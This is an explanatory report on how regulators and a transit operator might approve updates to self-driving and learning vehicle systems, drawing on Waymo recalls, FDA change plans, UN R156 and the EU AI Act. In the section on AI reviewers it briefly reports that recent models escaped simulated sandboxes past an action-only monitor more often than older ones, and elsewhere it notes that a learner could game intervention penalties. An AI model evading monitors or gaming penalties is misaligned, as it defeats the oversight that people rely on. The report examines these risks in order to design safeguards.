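The school-bus fault began with a release dated 20 August 2025, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had features to keep cars from blocking buses. The new release changed how it predicted other road users' intentions, and cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, before its field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. By 14 November, the cars had received 12 citations for this behaviour, and none had hit anyone.

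Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the company announced the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

A later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Better software for recognising buses would not necessarily have prevented this, so validation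 has to include the remote assistants as well as the network.

In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed it. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and the period includes the summer holidays.

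The freeway faults show how hard it is to know when to restart. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways nine days later.

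Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company said that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

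The July filing describes what the new software was meant to do but gives no test results, so an outsider cannot judge whether the evidence justified the return in June. If a second incursion had automatically ended freeway driving, the cars would have been off freeways by 6 November, before the three incidents on the 9th.

These incidents also came in clusters. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same roadworks. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes, which led to an earlier recall. Calculations that treat each vehicle's failures as independent therefore underestimate how quickly incidents can accumulate. After the first shuttle enters a closed street, the company should close that street to all of them within minutes, without waiting for a weekly review.

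### Who may halt the fleet, and what it can go back to

Waymo's Field Safety Committee can restrict operations before the Safety Board meets. In the flood case, the company restricted driving on the day of the event, four days before the Board decided on a recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to a California regulator, Waymo states more generally that it may change the operating conditions of some or all of its vehicles at any time.

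Stopping service should require less authority than restarting it. The shuttles' duty manager can already stop the whole fleet without asking the panel, and the company could also let attendants and remote operators halt a route. It should not penalise anyone for a false alarm made in good faith. Some of the best observers are outside the company. Austin's school buses had cameras that recorded cars passing them, but the district had to ask Waymo to stay away. The transit company could give the school on route 4 a phone number it can call to suspend service there until someone has investigated the complaint.

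The halt itself has to be safe. A hundred shuttles braking at once could block an ambulance or strand passengers on a tram line, so shuttles might normally continue to the next stop and let everyone off. They would stop immediately only if a fault made continuing too dangerous. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre shows why engineers need to test these responses as carefully as ordinary driving.

*Rollback*, or returning to an earlier version, is often the quickest remedy, but only if the earlier version lacks the fault and still works with the current maps and sensors. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with one particular release, so rolling back would probably have removed it. The company wrote a new fix instead and did not explain why in its filing. An older release might have brought back other faults, but a fix written in a hurry is also a new version that needs testing. Installing the fix in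 stages reduced the risk it posed but left some cars with the known fault for up to 12 more days.

Rolling back the software would not have reliably fixed the flood or roadworks faults, because those recalls cover versions going back to March 2022. Waymo instead had to restrict where and when its cars drove. The transit company should keep the previous version ready to install, and also decide in advance which routes, speeds or weather conditions it can drop at short notice.

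### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record looks very good beside these failures. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The pedestrian figure matches the "twelve times fewer" Waymo cited when announcing the school-bus recall, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Rivers reports that by September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

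Waymo's own staff made these comparisons, and they had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. But to cancel out a 95% reduction, the estimated human rate would have to be 20 times too high, which is hard to believe for serious crashes. The record is strong evidence that the fleet as a whole injures fewer people than human drivers would on the same kinds of road.

However, in its January 2026 letter Waymo described its published comparison as one for surface streets, so it could not show whether the cars were safe on freeways. The figures also pool many software versions, and a new release can be worse than the average of its predecessors. None of the school-bus violations behind the 2025 recall caused a collision, so they could not have raised the crash rate.

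A good average can hide a fault that injures people. Suppose human drivers on the shuttles' routes cause one injury crash per million km, the shuttles cause 0.2, and a new version adds 0.1, all of it at the school crossing. The fleet would still cause 70% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but if it drives 12 million km a year, the fault would injure about one more child each year.

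## Deciding which updates need a new human review

The panel's approval of shuttle release 3.2 ends as soon as anyone changes that version. That rule works if the developers release new software once or twice a year, but under *batch updating* they could release a retrained version every week. If a full human review takes 600 expert hours (illustrative, like the other shuttle figures), the company needs more reviewers the more often it releases.

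| Release plan | Full reviews a year | Light reviews a year (40 hours each) | Expert hours | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, full review each time | 4 | 0 | 2,400 | 1 to 2 |
| Monthly, full review each time | 12 | 0 | 7,200 | 4 |
| Weekly, full review each time | 52 | 0 | 31,200 | 18 |
| Weekly, full review for a tenth | 5.2 | 46.8 | About 5,000 | 3 |

Eighteen reviewers for 100 shuttles would be hard to pay for. They would spend most of their time comparing nearly identical versions, and people doing such work tend to miss rare faults. The last plan needs only three reviewers, but somebody has to decide which releases get the full review before anyone has reviewed them.

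### The cost of a wrong label

Suppose a tenth of the weekly releases, or 5.2 a year, contain a major change, and the people who sort the releases label 5% of those major releases as minor. Then 5.2 × 0.05 = 0.26 major releases a year, or about one every four years, skip the full review and run in all 100 shuttles. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.95^5.2 ≈ 23% in one year and 74% in five.

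The harm depends on what the reviews would have found. Assume that one in five major changes contains a serious fault, and one in 100 minor changes does. Assume also that a full review finds 70% of these faults and a light review 20%. Each year, major changes with the wrong label then contain 0.05 serious faults, and minor changes contain 0.47. Compared with reviewing everything fully, sorting lets through an extra

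(0.05 + 0.47) × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.26 serious faults a year.

The company saves about 26,000 hours and accepts about one more serious fault every four years. Only a tenth of that increase comes from wrong labels. The rest comes from changes correctly labelled minor, because there are so many of them and they now get only 40 hours each.

With these numbers, a sorting error rate of 5% might be tolerable if the company knew the rate was 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the company would need to label 59 major changes in a row correctly, which would take 11 years. It would also have to fully review releases labelled minor, since that is the only way to find out that a label was wrong.

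Seeding is faster. The test owner can prepare versions with a known harmful change, for example by retraining the network without pictures of wheelchairs, and mix them with the real candidates. Sixty seeded versions in a year would give a usable estimate, though only for the kinds of change the test owner thought of. The release system must also block the seeded versions from reaching a shuttle.

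Small changes can add up too. If each of 47 minor releases in a year shortens the distance at which the shuttle detects a pedestrian by 0.2%, nobody who compares each release only with the one before will notice, but by the end of the year the distance will have fallen by 9%. Engineers should compare each release with the last fully reviewed version as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, once a fault gets through, later versions with the same fault will look unchanged.

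The company could also avoid most of the sorting by releasing monthly. Every version would then get a full review, and this would take only about 2,200 more hours a year than the weekly plan. Fixes would wait longer, however, and if a release containing four weeks of changes failed, engineers would have to work out which change was responsible. For a fleet on six fixed routes, monthly releases still look like the better choice. When a fault is urgent, the company can close a route until the fix has passed its review.

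### Tracing the effects of a change

Engineers who maintain conventional software use *change impact analysis* to sort changes. They list the parts a change affects directly, then trace which other parts use them, which requirements depend on those parts and which tests exercise them. If someone rewrites the routine that opens the shuttle's doors, the trace might lead to the stop announcements and to the rule that the doors stay shut while the shuttle moves, but probably not to pedestrian detection.

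In *regression testing*, engineers repeat tests that the old version passed, to see whether the new version still passes them. They use the impact analysis to identify which tests they can skip.

Engineers can trace the effects of a change in a conventional program because it keeps different functions in different places, with connections they can follow. In a neural network, nearly every parameter contributes to nearly every output, so a change to any parameter can affect almost all of the network's behaviour. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies the name to the choice of training data and training settings as well as to the model's inputs.

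A toy detector shows how the damage can spread. Suppose it brakes when a score exceeds 0.5, where the score is 0.6 × (upright human shape) + 0.5 × (wheels). It keeps braking for empty shopping trolleys, so the developers retrain it with more pictures of trolleys, which lowers the weight on wheels from 0.5 to 0.15.

| Object | Upright shape | Wheels | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
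| Standing pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empty trolley | 0.2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The detector now ignores trolleys, as intended, and still brakes for standing pedestrians. But it no longer brakes for the wheelchair user, and the developers' description of the change would mention only trolleys.

Real networks have millions of parameters, but the same thing happens at each small step of training. If a step of size η reduces the error L on a training example z, the output f for some other scene x changes by roughly

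Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · ∇L(z).

The gradients ∇ measure how sensitive the output and the error are to each parameter. Their product is large when the two scenes depend on the same parameters, even if the scenes look unrelated to a person. Engineers can calculate this product only for scenes they have, so they can't check a street scene that nobody recorded. The approximation becomes unreliable after many thousands of steps, so they have to test the finished network.

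A sensible response is to rerun all automated tests of the learned parts on every release, rather than a selection, because computing time costs less than expert time. Engineers can also collect the recordings on which the old and new networks disagree, as they would after compressing a network. At 15 minutes per case, a light review of 40 hours covers 160 disagreements. The company could therefore require a full review of any release that has more than 160 disagreements or misses a person within 15 metres whom the old version detected.

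Rules like these sort releases by what the network does, which is safer than sorting them by what the developers meant to change. But the rules still depend on the recordings, so they may miss a new fault that affects people who rarely appear in the recordings.

### Regressions after retraining

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sijie Yan and colleagues studied these flips in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), and Yuqing Xie and colleagues found them across a standard set of language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). The flips occurred even when the new model was more accurate overall. Yan and colleagues reduced them by giving extra weight during training to examples that the old model had classified correctly. This makes updates less risky but may also preserve some of the old model's flaws.

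Retraining can change a model's behaviour even if the data stays the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier repeatedly from different random starting points. The models scored almost the same on the standard test but differed much more on distorted images. A reviewer could not have told from the standard test scores which model would work best with, say, a dirty camera.

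In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while performance on some other tasks improved. The drop was partly because the June version responded less to a request to reason step by step, so the model may not have lost the underlying ability, but that made little difference to anyone who relied on the March version's answers.

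An update can also do harm by making different mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate model can make a human and an AI perform worse together, because the person has learned when to trust the old model. A remote operator who knows that the shuttle handles parked vans well may not check those scenes after an update makes it worse at them.

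There is less evidence from roads, but it is more directly relevant. The Waymo release behind the school-bus violations changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so a person sorting changes by their stated purpose would have had little reason to ask about school buses. In October 2021, Tesla rolled back a test release of its driving software after cars braked for no reason, and later recalled nearly 12,000 vehicles. A communication fault between two onboard chips, rather than retraining, had disrupted the vision networks. A change impact analysis should therefore cover the conventional software that feeds the network, even when the network stays the same.

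These cases show that regressions happen, sometimes far from the intended change, but not how often. Companies seldom publish how many of their release candidates get worse at something important. The one-in-five figure above is an assumption, and the transit company would have to replace it with a rate from its own records.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can review some updates before manufacturers make them. A manufacturer can submit a *pre-approved change plan* with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

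FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The guidance is not binding and does not cover vehicles, but the structure would suit the shuttles.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes | What a shuttle plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and how the device should perform afterwards | Retrain the pedestrian detector on new recordings from the six routes; same sensors, computer and speeds |
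| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the results required | Test on the vehicle's computer; no new misses within 15 metres; separate limits for children and wheelchair users; five shuttles first |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, and how the protocol limits the risks | Fewer needless stops, but a risk of missing unusual pedestrians, which the separate limits address |

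FDA staff explained at a webinar in January 2025 how a manufacturer should use an authorised plan. The manufacturer first checks whether the plan describes the change, then whether it followed the plan's methods and achieved the specified performance. If so, it documents the change and releases it. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and in most cases these require a new submission. A retrained model that misses its performance target is therefore outside the plan, even if the plan described the retraining exactly.

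Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, as does making a significant device change that the plan does not cover. After such a device change, the manufacturer has to establish the plan again for the modified device.

The agency's 2019 discussion paper illustrates the boundary with hypothetical software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more patients. If retraining achieves that, the manufacturer can release the new version without a new review. If the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, the new version needs a review because doctors would use it for a different purpose.

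The main strength of a change plan is that, like any good acceptance criterion, it fixes the required results before anyone has seen the new model. The FDA also prevents a series of updates it never reviewed from becoming the standard for someone else's product. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan.

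A change plan protects only against the regressions it tests for. The toy detector would pass a protocol that set one limit for all pedestrians, as long as wheelchair users were a small part of the test set. Reviewers should therefore spend more time on the plan's list of groups and situations than on its description of the planned improvement.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps a nurse or doctor hold an ultrasound probe correctly to take pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change plan in its 2021 action plan for AI software. The rule the agency created for this class of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must identify the level of change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and must set out the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing smaller changes.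 In one of the studies behind the authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged the pictures. Experts can score pictures from a new version in the same way, which makes retesting convenient. A shuttle's encounters with pedestrians are harder to score because the pedestrians respond to what it does.

Few manufacturers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. The first of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023.

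Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. Some manufacturers may not expect to make changes that would need a new submission, so they would gain nothing from a plan. The count also can't show whether devices with plans are safer. To find that out, researchers would have to follow updates to these devices in use.

The public information about these plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for only 72% of the plans. The missing parts may exist in confidential files, but a hospital can't consult those. Of the notification plans they found, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% included writing to users directly. The transit company should insist on direct notice, because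 its attendants and remote operators need to know what has changed before the next shift.

### Vehicle rules for software updates

Vehicle regulators audit the manufacturer's procedure for handling updates. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have a *software update management system*. According to the 2021 text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the certificate for this system lasts at most three years, and the authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still complies.

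The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, and counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. A retrained network therefore falls within it even if nobody has edited a line of code. For every update, the manufacturer has to work through roughly these questions:

1. Is the update compatible with the last known hardware and software of each vehicle that will receive it?
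2. Does it affect any system that has type approval, or any parameter on which that approval relied?
3. Does it add, alter or enable a function, and do the earlier test results still cover the vehicle?
4. Does it affect anything else that the vehicle needs for safe operation?

The manufacturer must keep the answers, record whether it sought approval for the update, and confirm that the update passed verification and validation. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

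For learned behaviour, the hardest of these questions is whether the earlier test results still apply to the vehicle. With conventional software, an engineer can often answer it by tracing dependencies. After retraining, a strict engineer would say that no earlier result applies until the test is repeated, while a lenient one would accept the earlier results because the average score had not changed. The regulation requires a process for answering the question but doesn't set a threshold. An auditor can confirm that the process exists without knowing how often it gives the wrong answer, so the company needs to test it with seeded changes.

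Regulation No. 185, the new rules for driverless vehicles, requires systems to be able to take software updates, according to Inside Global Tech. It also makes it harder to decide which updates need a new review, because the first approval rests more on a safety case than on fixed tests. Under the older Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping, a manufacturer notifies the authority of a modification, and the authority can revise the documents, extend the approval or require a new one. An authority that follows the same process for a modified driverless system has to judge whether the safety case still holds for the retrained network, which it can't do just by repeating a short list of tests.

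Regulators are still debating how far to rely on management systems. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an additional *AI management system* covering data, model development, validation and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one of its aims is to avoid re-approving model updates. This would spare authorities a workload they could not handle if releases were weekly, but it would also let the manufacturer decide which changes deserve attention.

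Governments do not fully trust each other's audits either. Several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of management system certificates when experts raised the question, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

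This resembles the American plan, except that the FDA reviews and authorises each change plan. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the planned changes might get no outside review before the system goes on sale. For medical devices that already need an outside assessment, that assessment also covers the AI requirements.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the duties only once their design changes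 significantly, which gives a provider a reason to describe a redesign as a minor update.

The Act largely leaves road vehicles and aircraft to their own legislation, so its rules would apply to the shuttle only if the EU wrote similar ones into vehicle law. The trolley update can still be used to compare all three approaches. A plan like the FDA's would allow the update if it met the required results, and would stop it only if the protocol included wheelchair users. Under Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer might conclude that the old tests still covered the vehicle and never ask the authority. Under rules like the AI Act's, retraining foreseen in the documentation would not count as a substantial modification. In each case, the outcome depends on whether somebody considered wheelchair users before the update.

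### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could take over much of the sorting and checking. An AI system could read the description of a change, examine where the old and new networks disagree, and suggest a label. It could also search a week of driving logs for the causes of hard braking, or revise the safety case for the new version. Because it costs little to run, it could examine all 10,000 simulated scenarios for every weekly release, which human reviewers could not do.

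In 2013 Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues built statistical models to predict which changes to conventional programs would introduce defects. The models found about 64% of these changes. If software that sorted the shuttles' changes found the same share of major ones, it would label almost two major changes a year as minor. Such a tool is useful for deciding what to look at first, but it would miss far too many major changes to justify skipping a review.

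Language models did poorly at reading logs in 2025. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, used failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best for identifying the step where the error occurred was right in only 14.2%. In *TRAIL*, by Darshan Deshpande and colleagues, models had to locate and classify errors in 148 records of AI agents at work, and the best model scored 11%. These scores are a poor guide to what a company could use today, because models have improved enormously since then and both tests used logs of software agents rather than vehicles. But the first test does show that a tool can identify the faulty component much more reliably than the moment of the fault, so the company should measure the two separately.

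Better models do not necessarily make monitoring easier, because the systems under review improve too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that when it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. This finding is relevant if a general-purpose model drives the shuttle, or if an AI agent writes both the update and the description the sorter uses. It is less relevant to a camera network, which has no instructions to escape and does not try to deceive anyone.

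Shared errors are a more general problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as capabilities grew.

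Buying the reviewing model from another supplier is therefore only a partial remedy. These studies covered language models answering questions, and a camera network may fail for quite different reasons than a language model that reviews its drives. But if both were trained on the same public dataset of street scenes, they may well fail to detect the same person.

The company can measure this directly. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 5% of seeded faults. The test owner gives it 30 recordings in which the shuttle's own network failed to detect someone, and it misses the person in 12 of them. Its miss rate in the cases that matter most is 40%, so a safety case that used the 5% figure would understate that rate by a factor of eight.

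Drafting a safety case is easier to automate than judging one. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Oluwafemi Odu and colleagues (2025) had two versions of GPT-4 fill in standard argument templates. The models could follow the templates but got some of the relationships within them wrong. The researchers concluded that the models fell short of human experts and recommended a semi-automatic approach. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot in fluent text, particularly for a panel that has read 40 similar versions that year.

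A program can at least check that every claim in the draft points to a test result for the right version. The company could also use a second AI system to look for objections, such as that a claim about wet roads relies on dry-road tests. This is a safer use of AI, because a person can check each objection and a false one only wastes time. If the same model writes the update, labels it and drafts the argument for releasing it, one misunderstanding about wheelchairs could go unchallenged through all three steps.

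### What people still decide

The company can limit the damage from a poor AI sorter by letting it move a release up to full review but never down. Written rules would set the minimum level of review, for example a full review for any new sensor, route or speed, or for any new failure to detect a person nearby. If the AI system then wrongly escalated a tenth of the minor releases, it would add about 4.7 full reviews a year, or 2,600 hours after subtracting the light reviews they replace. That is expensive, roughly one and a half extra staff, but the company can see the cost and adjust the system. If the system could also move releases down, the company might not notice a mistake until someone was injured.

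People also have to set those rules and decide which groups of pedestrians need their own limit. More data cannot settle whether a version that stops needlessly half as often should be allowed to be slightly worse at detecting scooters, because that is a choice about who bears the risk. Scooter riders might choose differently from passengers. The panel should make this choice in writing when it approves the change plan, so that it isn't left to an engineer doing a 40-hour light review the day before release.

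The panel would still be responsible for every weekly release, including those it never discussed. It should therefore set an expiry date and a maximum number of updates for each change plan, and read the list of updates released under it. If an update causes a fault that the protocol did not detect, the panel should suspend the plan and send every release to full review until someone finds out why.

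## Approving systems that learn while in operation

Reviewing an update takes time, and the version has to stay the same until the reviewers finish. Suppose the transit company lets each shuttle retrain itself overnight on the day's recordings (all fleet figures are illustrative, as before). A hundred shuttles then produce 36,500 versions a year. Light reviews of 40 hours each would occupy more than 800 full-time people. Even with that many reviewers, if a review takes two days, the shuttle will have replaced the version before they approve it.

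Counting crash-free distance was already too slow for monthly releases, and it is unworkable here. Each version drives about 333 km, so a day without an injury crash shows only that the version causes fewer than one such crash per 111 km.

If the company held back every change until somebody had approved it, it would be doing batch updating with 100 separate products. Otherwise, the panel has to approve things that stay fixed while the shuttles change: the starting version, the learning procedure and the limits that no change may exceed. Three million crash-free km can then count as evidence about the procedure, provided the shuttles keep learning under similar conditions, because a procedure that has worked for a year can still fail in the first week of snow. The same record provides little evidence about the version running tonight.

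### Limiting what may change

The company could freeze the network and let each shuttle adjust only a few quantities that engineers understand. Brakes wear, for example, so a shuttle could estimate from its own stops how quickly it slows down, and use that figure to decide when to brake. At 5 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second, an estimate of *a* m/s² means that the shuttle starts its emergency stop at a distance of

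2.5 + 25/(2a) metres.

The approved deceleration of 2.5 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 7.5 metres. If the shuttle may learn any value from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance will be between 7.5 and 10.8 metres. A reviewer can test both ends of the range and know that every value in between gives a distance in between. An upper limit of 3.5 m/s² would be dangerous, because the shuttle could then start braking only 6.1 metres from the point where it must stop. If its brakes had not improved, it would stop 1.4 metres past that point.

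A system that adjusts only one number while in operation is easy to check if that number has a steady effect. With ten adjustable quantities, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of minimum and maximum values, and the worst combination may not be among them because it may include intermediate values.

Even when each of a network's parameters can change only slightly, the combined effect on its output can be large. Suppose a detector computes a score by multiplying 1,000 inputs, averaging 0.5, by 1,000 weights and adding the results. If learning can move each weight by at most 0.001, the score can still shift by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5 when all the changes push it the same way. A pedestrian's score could then fall from 0.9 to 0.4, below the threshold for braking.

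Limits on behaviour are safer. The shuttle could run the approved network alongside the adapted one and brake whenever either detects a person. In any given scene, it would then brake for everyone the approved network detects, whatever the adapted one had learned. Learning could still add needless stops, so the company would need to limit those too.

A value inside the permitted range can also be wrong at a particular moment. A shuttle that learned a braking rate of 2.5 m/s² during a dry week would plan to stop in 7.5 metres on the first wet morning, when it would need 9. A similar problem contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967. Its control system adjusted the strength of its own corrections in flight. After the pilot, Michael Adams, had recovered from a spin, the system began to oscillate and failed to reduce its corrections. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

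### A monitor with a verified fallback

Engineers can also leave the learned part free to change and guard the shuttle against its mistakes. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *simplex* design for this purpose in the 1990s, originally for conventional software. It works in five steps:

1. Engineers build a simple fallback controller, such as one that brakes in a straight line, and verify it by conventional methods.
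2. They work out the set of situations from which the fallback can still prevent a collision.
3. Several times a second, a runtime monitor checks whether the shuttle will still be in that set at the next check, whatever the learned part does in the meantime.
4. If it might not be, the fallback takes over.
5. A separate rule determines when the learned part may drive again, so that control doesn't flip back and forth.

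The fallback needs 7.5 metres to stop the shuttle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the shuttle can travel another 0.5 metres between checks, and the distance sensor may be wrong by 0.5 metres. The fallback must therefore take over when an obstacle is 8.5 metres away. This assumes that the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 metres a second covers 3.9 metres before the shuttle stops, which raises the distance to 12.4 metres.

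This part of the safety argument is attractive to an approver because it depends only on the monitor, the fallback and a few assumptions about brakes, sensors and people, all of which stay fixed whatever the network learns. However, a cautious monitor intervenes often, and the company may be tempted to loosen it.

Learning can still weaken the protection even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the learned part needs intervention once per 1,000 km, and the monitor or the fallback fails in one of every 10,000 such cases. That gives one unprotected event per 10 million km. If the shuttle learns to drive less cautiously and needs intervention once per 100 km, the rate rises to one per million km. The panel should therefore limit how often the monitor may intervene, and freeze the learning when a shuttle exceeds that limit.

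The fallback also has to suit the situation. Braking in a straight line is a poor response on tram tracks, and it doesn't help someone already underneath the vehicle, as in the Cruise crash.

### Hazards that nobody specified

A monitor protects people only from hazards that someone has specified and that its sensors can detect. Suppose each shuttle learns to get through crossings faster. It may learn to creep forward while pedestrians are deciding whether to cross, because this makes them step back. It never comes within two metres of anyone, so a monitor that measures distance never intervenes. Elderly people may stop using the crossing because they feel intimidated, which no one specified as a hazard.

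Sensing can fail even when the rule is right. If the monitor and the network use the same camera, low sun can blind both. Learning can make this worse if the training procedure penalises every intervention, because the shuttle can reduce its penalties either by driving more safely or by favouring places where the monitor's sensors detect less.

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain why this problem is hard to solve through engineering. If engineers could list every condition that calls for the system to adapt, they could have designed the original system to handle those conditions. A supervising component adds protection against surprises only if it uses a fundamentally different model of the world and can notice things the main system cannot. Even then, somebody has to decide what it should treat as dangerous. Burton and McDermid still see some value in the arrangement,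 for instance when the main system optimises performance and the supervising component restricts it for safety.

An approver can act on this argument by asking for a list of the hazards the monitor covers and a list of the hazards in the safety case that it doesn't. The monitor gives no protection against the hazards on the second list, so the panel should not let the learned behaviour change unless another check covers those hazards.

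### Shielding a system that learns by trial

A system that uses reinforcement learning normally has to make mistakes to improve. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, point out that people working close to a robot can't tolerate those mistakes. A *shield* either removes dangerous actions from the learner's options before it chooses, or replaces a dangerous choice before the system carries it out.

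To build one, engineers make a simplified model of the system and its surroundings, write down what must never happen, and compute which actions keep that promise whatever the surroundings do. Take a street divided into cells. Someone is standing beside a crossing and may step onto it at any time. In each step the shuttle raises its speed by one, holds it or lowers it by one, and then moves that many cells. Braking from speed *v* therefore takes

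(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 cells,

which is none from speed 1, one cell from speed 2 and three from speed 3. The shield allows an action only if the shuttle could still stop before the crossing afterwards.

| Free cells before the crossing | Speed | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Blocked: leaves 1 cell at speed 3 | Allowed: leaves 2 cells at speed 2 | Allowed: leaves 3 cells at speed 1 |
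| 2 | 2 | Blocked: enters the crossing | Blocked: leaves 0 cells at speed 2 | Allowed: leaves 1 cell at speed 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Blocked: enters the crossing | Blocked: enters the crossing | Allowed: stops |

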